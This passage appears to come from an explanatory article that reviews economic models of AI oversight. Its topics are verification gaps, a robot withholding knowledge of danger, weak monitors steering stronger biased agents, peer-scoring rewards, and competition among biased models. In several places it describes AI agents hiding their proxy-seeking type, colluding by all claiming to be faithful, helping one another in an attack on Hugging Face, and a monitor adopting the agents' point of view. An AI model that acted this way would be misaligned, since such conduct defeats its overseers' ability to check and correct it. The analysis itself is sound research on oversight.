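| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm gains by using agents without checking their work, while other people bear much of the risk, so unverified work accumulates. Catalini and colleagues add that fewer people may be able to check the work in future, because firms automate the junior jobs in which people used to become experts, and the remaining experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

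The formal part of the theory consists of the costs of automation and verification, the gap between them, the share of agents' work that people can verify, and the division of human time between measured and unmeasured work. In the theory, the gap widens because automation gets cheaper faster than verification. Whether that is true, and for which tasks, is an empirical question. The claim that AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months is a forecast. So is the "Hollow Economy", a future of high measured output and little real benefit, which Catalini and colleagues consider avoidable.

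An overseer's limited capacity matters most when someone has to check every output. If each check takes more resources, a principal could check less often and raise the penalties to compensate, although rare audits with heavy penalties did little to improve the model that Wang and colleagues trained.

### When the agent knows more than the overseer

Oversight can fail even when the overseer is attentive and the agent shares her goals exactly. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. The robot's sensors reveal whether the shelf is damaged, which the operator can't see, but the robot doesn't know, as she does, how much she values speed and safety.

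| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if shelf is sound | Chance if shelf is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| The robot drops the item | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | 200 | 15% | 0% |
| 30% faster | 500 | 80% | 0% |

On average, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot can go ahead or ask first, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. The operator decides whether she would step in if asked, without knowing whether the robot will ask.

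She believes there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets the robot proceed. The robot knows that the shelf is damaged, but it expects that asking a question would reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing else. It therefore doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls. Neither could do better by changing only their own choice.

Tong calls this harm avoidable because it disappears if both sides understand that a question means danger. The operator would then stop the grab whenever the robot asked, and the loss from damage would fall from 840 to 100. The robot is only 50% sure that the operator has the values in the table, and Tong counts no benefit from asking if she doesn't. Even so, the understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal.

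Without it, the operator may learn from experience if the same hidden condition persists. She should step in once she thinks the chance that the shelf is damaged is above about 34%. A single normal pick would raise her estimate from 30% to 46%, since normal picks are twice as likely with a damaged shelf. But if the shelf is damaged, the first event she can learn from is an accident 90% of the time.

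Questions also become less informative if the agent asks too often. If only 1% of shelves were damaged and the robot asked about more than 2% of the sound ones, the operator would do better to ignore its questions. A coding agent that requests approval for every routine command is well past that point, so its user has a sensible reason to click "yes", in addition to fatigue.

The solution depends on shared aims. An agent rewarded for the number of items it picks would have a reason to stay silent about the shelf, whatever the two sides had agreed.

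### A weak monitor over a stronger agent

AI systems can check one another when human attention is scarce, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence if the checker has the same blind spots as the agent. A checker without those blind spots may still not be loyal to the principal.

Bergemann and colleagues study a weak monitor that oversees a stronger agent. As in their model of caps, the agent sees the right action but prefers one that is higher by its bias. The monitor can't see the right action or do the work itself. It knows the agent's bias, perhaps from reading the agent's reasoning, and may have a bias of its own. It can control the agent by granting or refusing permission to act, choosing a set of allowed actions, or setting the agent's reward.

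To compare the three, suppose that the right action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the agent's bias is 0.3. If the monitor refuses permission, a default action of 0.5 applies. The allowed set is everything up to a cap, and the reward is a charge for each unit of action. The principal's average loss is then:

| What the monitor chooses | Monitor with no bias | Monitor with a bias of 0.1 |
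|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Cap | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| Charge per unit | 0 | 0.010 |

The biased monitor grants permission that the unbiased monitor refuses, and it sets the cap at 0.9 instead of 0.7. The charge works best because it shifts every action by the same amount, which lets the monitor make the agent do exactly what it wants. This is a drawback if the monitor is less loyal than the agent. With a monitor bias of 0.5, the charge leads to a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for permission.

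Bergemann and colleagues show that the principal can get the right action every time without knowing the monitor's bias. The principal decides in advance which reward schedules the monitor may choose from, and can pick them so that every monitor does best by choosing the schedule that makes the agent take the right action.

An example menu shows how this is possible. Each schedule is meant for one level of bias and includes the charge that exactly corrects it. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 would like to give an agent with a bias of 0.3 the schedule meant for 0.2, so that the agent overshoots by 0.1. To prevent this, each schedule also offers a prize for an absurd action, such as 3. The prize is just too small to tempt an agent with the intended bias, but an agent with a larger bias will take it when the right action is close to 1. Under the schedule for 0.2, the agent with a bias of 0.3 would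 choose 3 in a tenth of cases. The monitor's own average loss would be 0.38, compared with 0.01 under the correct schedule. A similar prize for an absurdly low action deters mistakes in the other direction.

The principal can use this menu without knowing the monitor's bias, provided that the bias isn't enormous, but the menu punishes honest errors as harshly as disloyalty. If the monitor underestimated the agent's bias by 0.02, the principal's average loss would be 0.081, which is higher than with a loyal monitor and a simple cap. A real monitor that infers an agent's aims from its written reasoning would probably make a larger error than that.

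### Rewards that depend on other agents

A principal with several agents can use what each one believes about the others. Bergemann and colleagues show that if different types of agent hold different beliefs about their peers, and rewards are free and unlimited, the principal can bring about any outcome it wants. It first rewards honesty by scoring each agent's report against the others' reports. It then sets rewards that cancel each agent's private preferences, so that the desired action is the agent's best choice.

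Suppose two agents in the worked example come from similar training, so their types tend to match. A proxy-seeking agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is proxy-seeking too, while a faithful agent thinks the chance is 10%. These beliefs are consistent with 20% of agents being proxy-seeking overall. Each agent reports its own type. The principal treats a report of "proxy-seeking" as a 60% forecast that the other agent will report the same, and a report of "faithful" as a 10% forecast that the other will report "proxy-seeking". It then penalises each agent by *K* times the squared error of its forecast. If the other agent reports honestly, a proxy-seeking agent loses 0.24*K* on average by telling the truth and 0.49*K* by claiming to be faithful.

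A proxy-seeking agent that passes as faithful avoids a cap of 8 and gains 12.8 per task, so the principal needs a *K* above 51. If the two beliefs were 24% and 19%, the principal would need a *K* above 5,120, and if they were the same, no penalty would be large enough.

The agents can also easily defeat this scheme. If both always claim to be faithful, each loses only 0.01*K*, and neither gains by being honest alone. They can do this without communicating. Bergemann and colleagues look for rewards that make honesty stable, and leave the harder problem of ruling out all bad stable outcomes to future work.

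Another approach makes one agent's reward depend on what another does. Bergemann and colleagues show that a principal who knows how the agents' biases are related, but not how large they are, can get every agent to act very close to the right action. In the simplest case, two agents have equal and opposite biases, and each is penalised by *K* times the squared difference between their actions. The penalty gives each agent a reason to move towards the other, and the right action is halfway between them. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.3, each agent's error is 0.3 when *K* is 0, 0.1 when *K* is 1, and about 0.01 when *K* is 10.

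Collusion would do no harm here, because the agents' biases cancel out and the right action is also the best compromise for them. The scheme fails if the principal is wrong about the biases. For example, two agents that both have a bias of 0.3 already agree, so they incur no penalty and both stay 0.3 too high.

### Whether real agents fit the theory

Those rare audits suggest that very large penalties can be a poor way to train a model, even though a training reward costs no money, however large it is. After training, a reward works only if the agent responds to it, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed its payoffs far more closely than Fable 5 did in Malenfant's game. A scheme that relied on precise incentives would work on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on Fable 5. Bergemann and colleagues also accept that current agents may lack the sophisticated beliefs about one another that the theory allows for.

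The assumption that agents don't collude is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents risked their own scores to help the group. Even without colluding, an AI monitor may adopt the point of view of the agents it reviews, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when reviewing the records of that attack.

### Competition between differently biased agents

A principal that can't design the agents' rewards may still benefit from competition. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who consults AI models from several providers, none of which shares her aims. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' preferences comes close to the user's, or technically that her utility function lies near the *convex hull* of theirs.

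Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model values good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Every drug has one manufacturer, so averaging all the models' preferences gives each drug the same advantage, and only the quality of treatment makes a difference. This works only if every relevant company has a model, because no weighting of the others will give a missing company's drugs a fair chance.

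In one version, the user tests every model and then uses only the best. If that model served her less well than a perfectly aligned one would, any provider could win her over by offering an aligned model. Her preferences are an average of the providers' preferences, so a change that is better for her must be better for at least one of them, and that provider has a reason to switch. The outcome is therefore stable only when she gets nearly what perfect alignment would give her. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who talks to all the models before each decision, under further assumptions about what the conversations can teach her.

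The experiments used up to 100 variants of a prompt to produce judgements of ethical scenarios and films, and treated these judgements as the preferences of different AI models. The best weighted average matched the target judgements much better than any single model did. It could not have done worse than the best single model, since giving one model all the weight is also a weighted average, but the size of the improvement is informative. Real opinion polls showed the same pattern.

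This approach requires much less of the user than the coupled rewards of Bergemann and colleagues, because she doesn't set rewards or need to know which model has which bias. But providers have to commit to how their models will behave, and the user has to be able to measure how well each model serves her to pick the best one. If she could do that reliably, hidden types would be much less of a problem. The biases also have to differ in the right way, and models with similar training may share them. The Qwen and Llama reward models that Wang and colleagues tested both failed to mark down answers that went along with a user's mistake, so averaging the two models would not remove that fault.

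Proxy-seeking agents in the worked example can fail the condition too. Each agent values *e* − ½*ce*², while the principal values *e* − ½*ke*². An average of the agents' preferences has the same form, with an effort cost between their lowest and highest *c*. If *k* is 0.1, one agent with a *c* of 0.025 and another with a *c* of 0.2 are enough to meet the condition. But if every agent's *c* is below *k*, they all choose more effort than the principal wants, and adding more competitors of the same kind doesn't reduce the excess.
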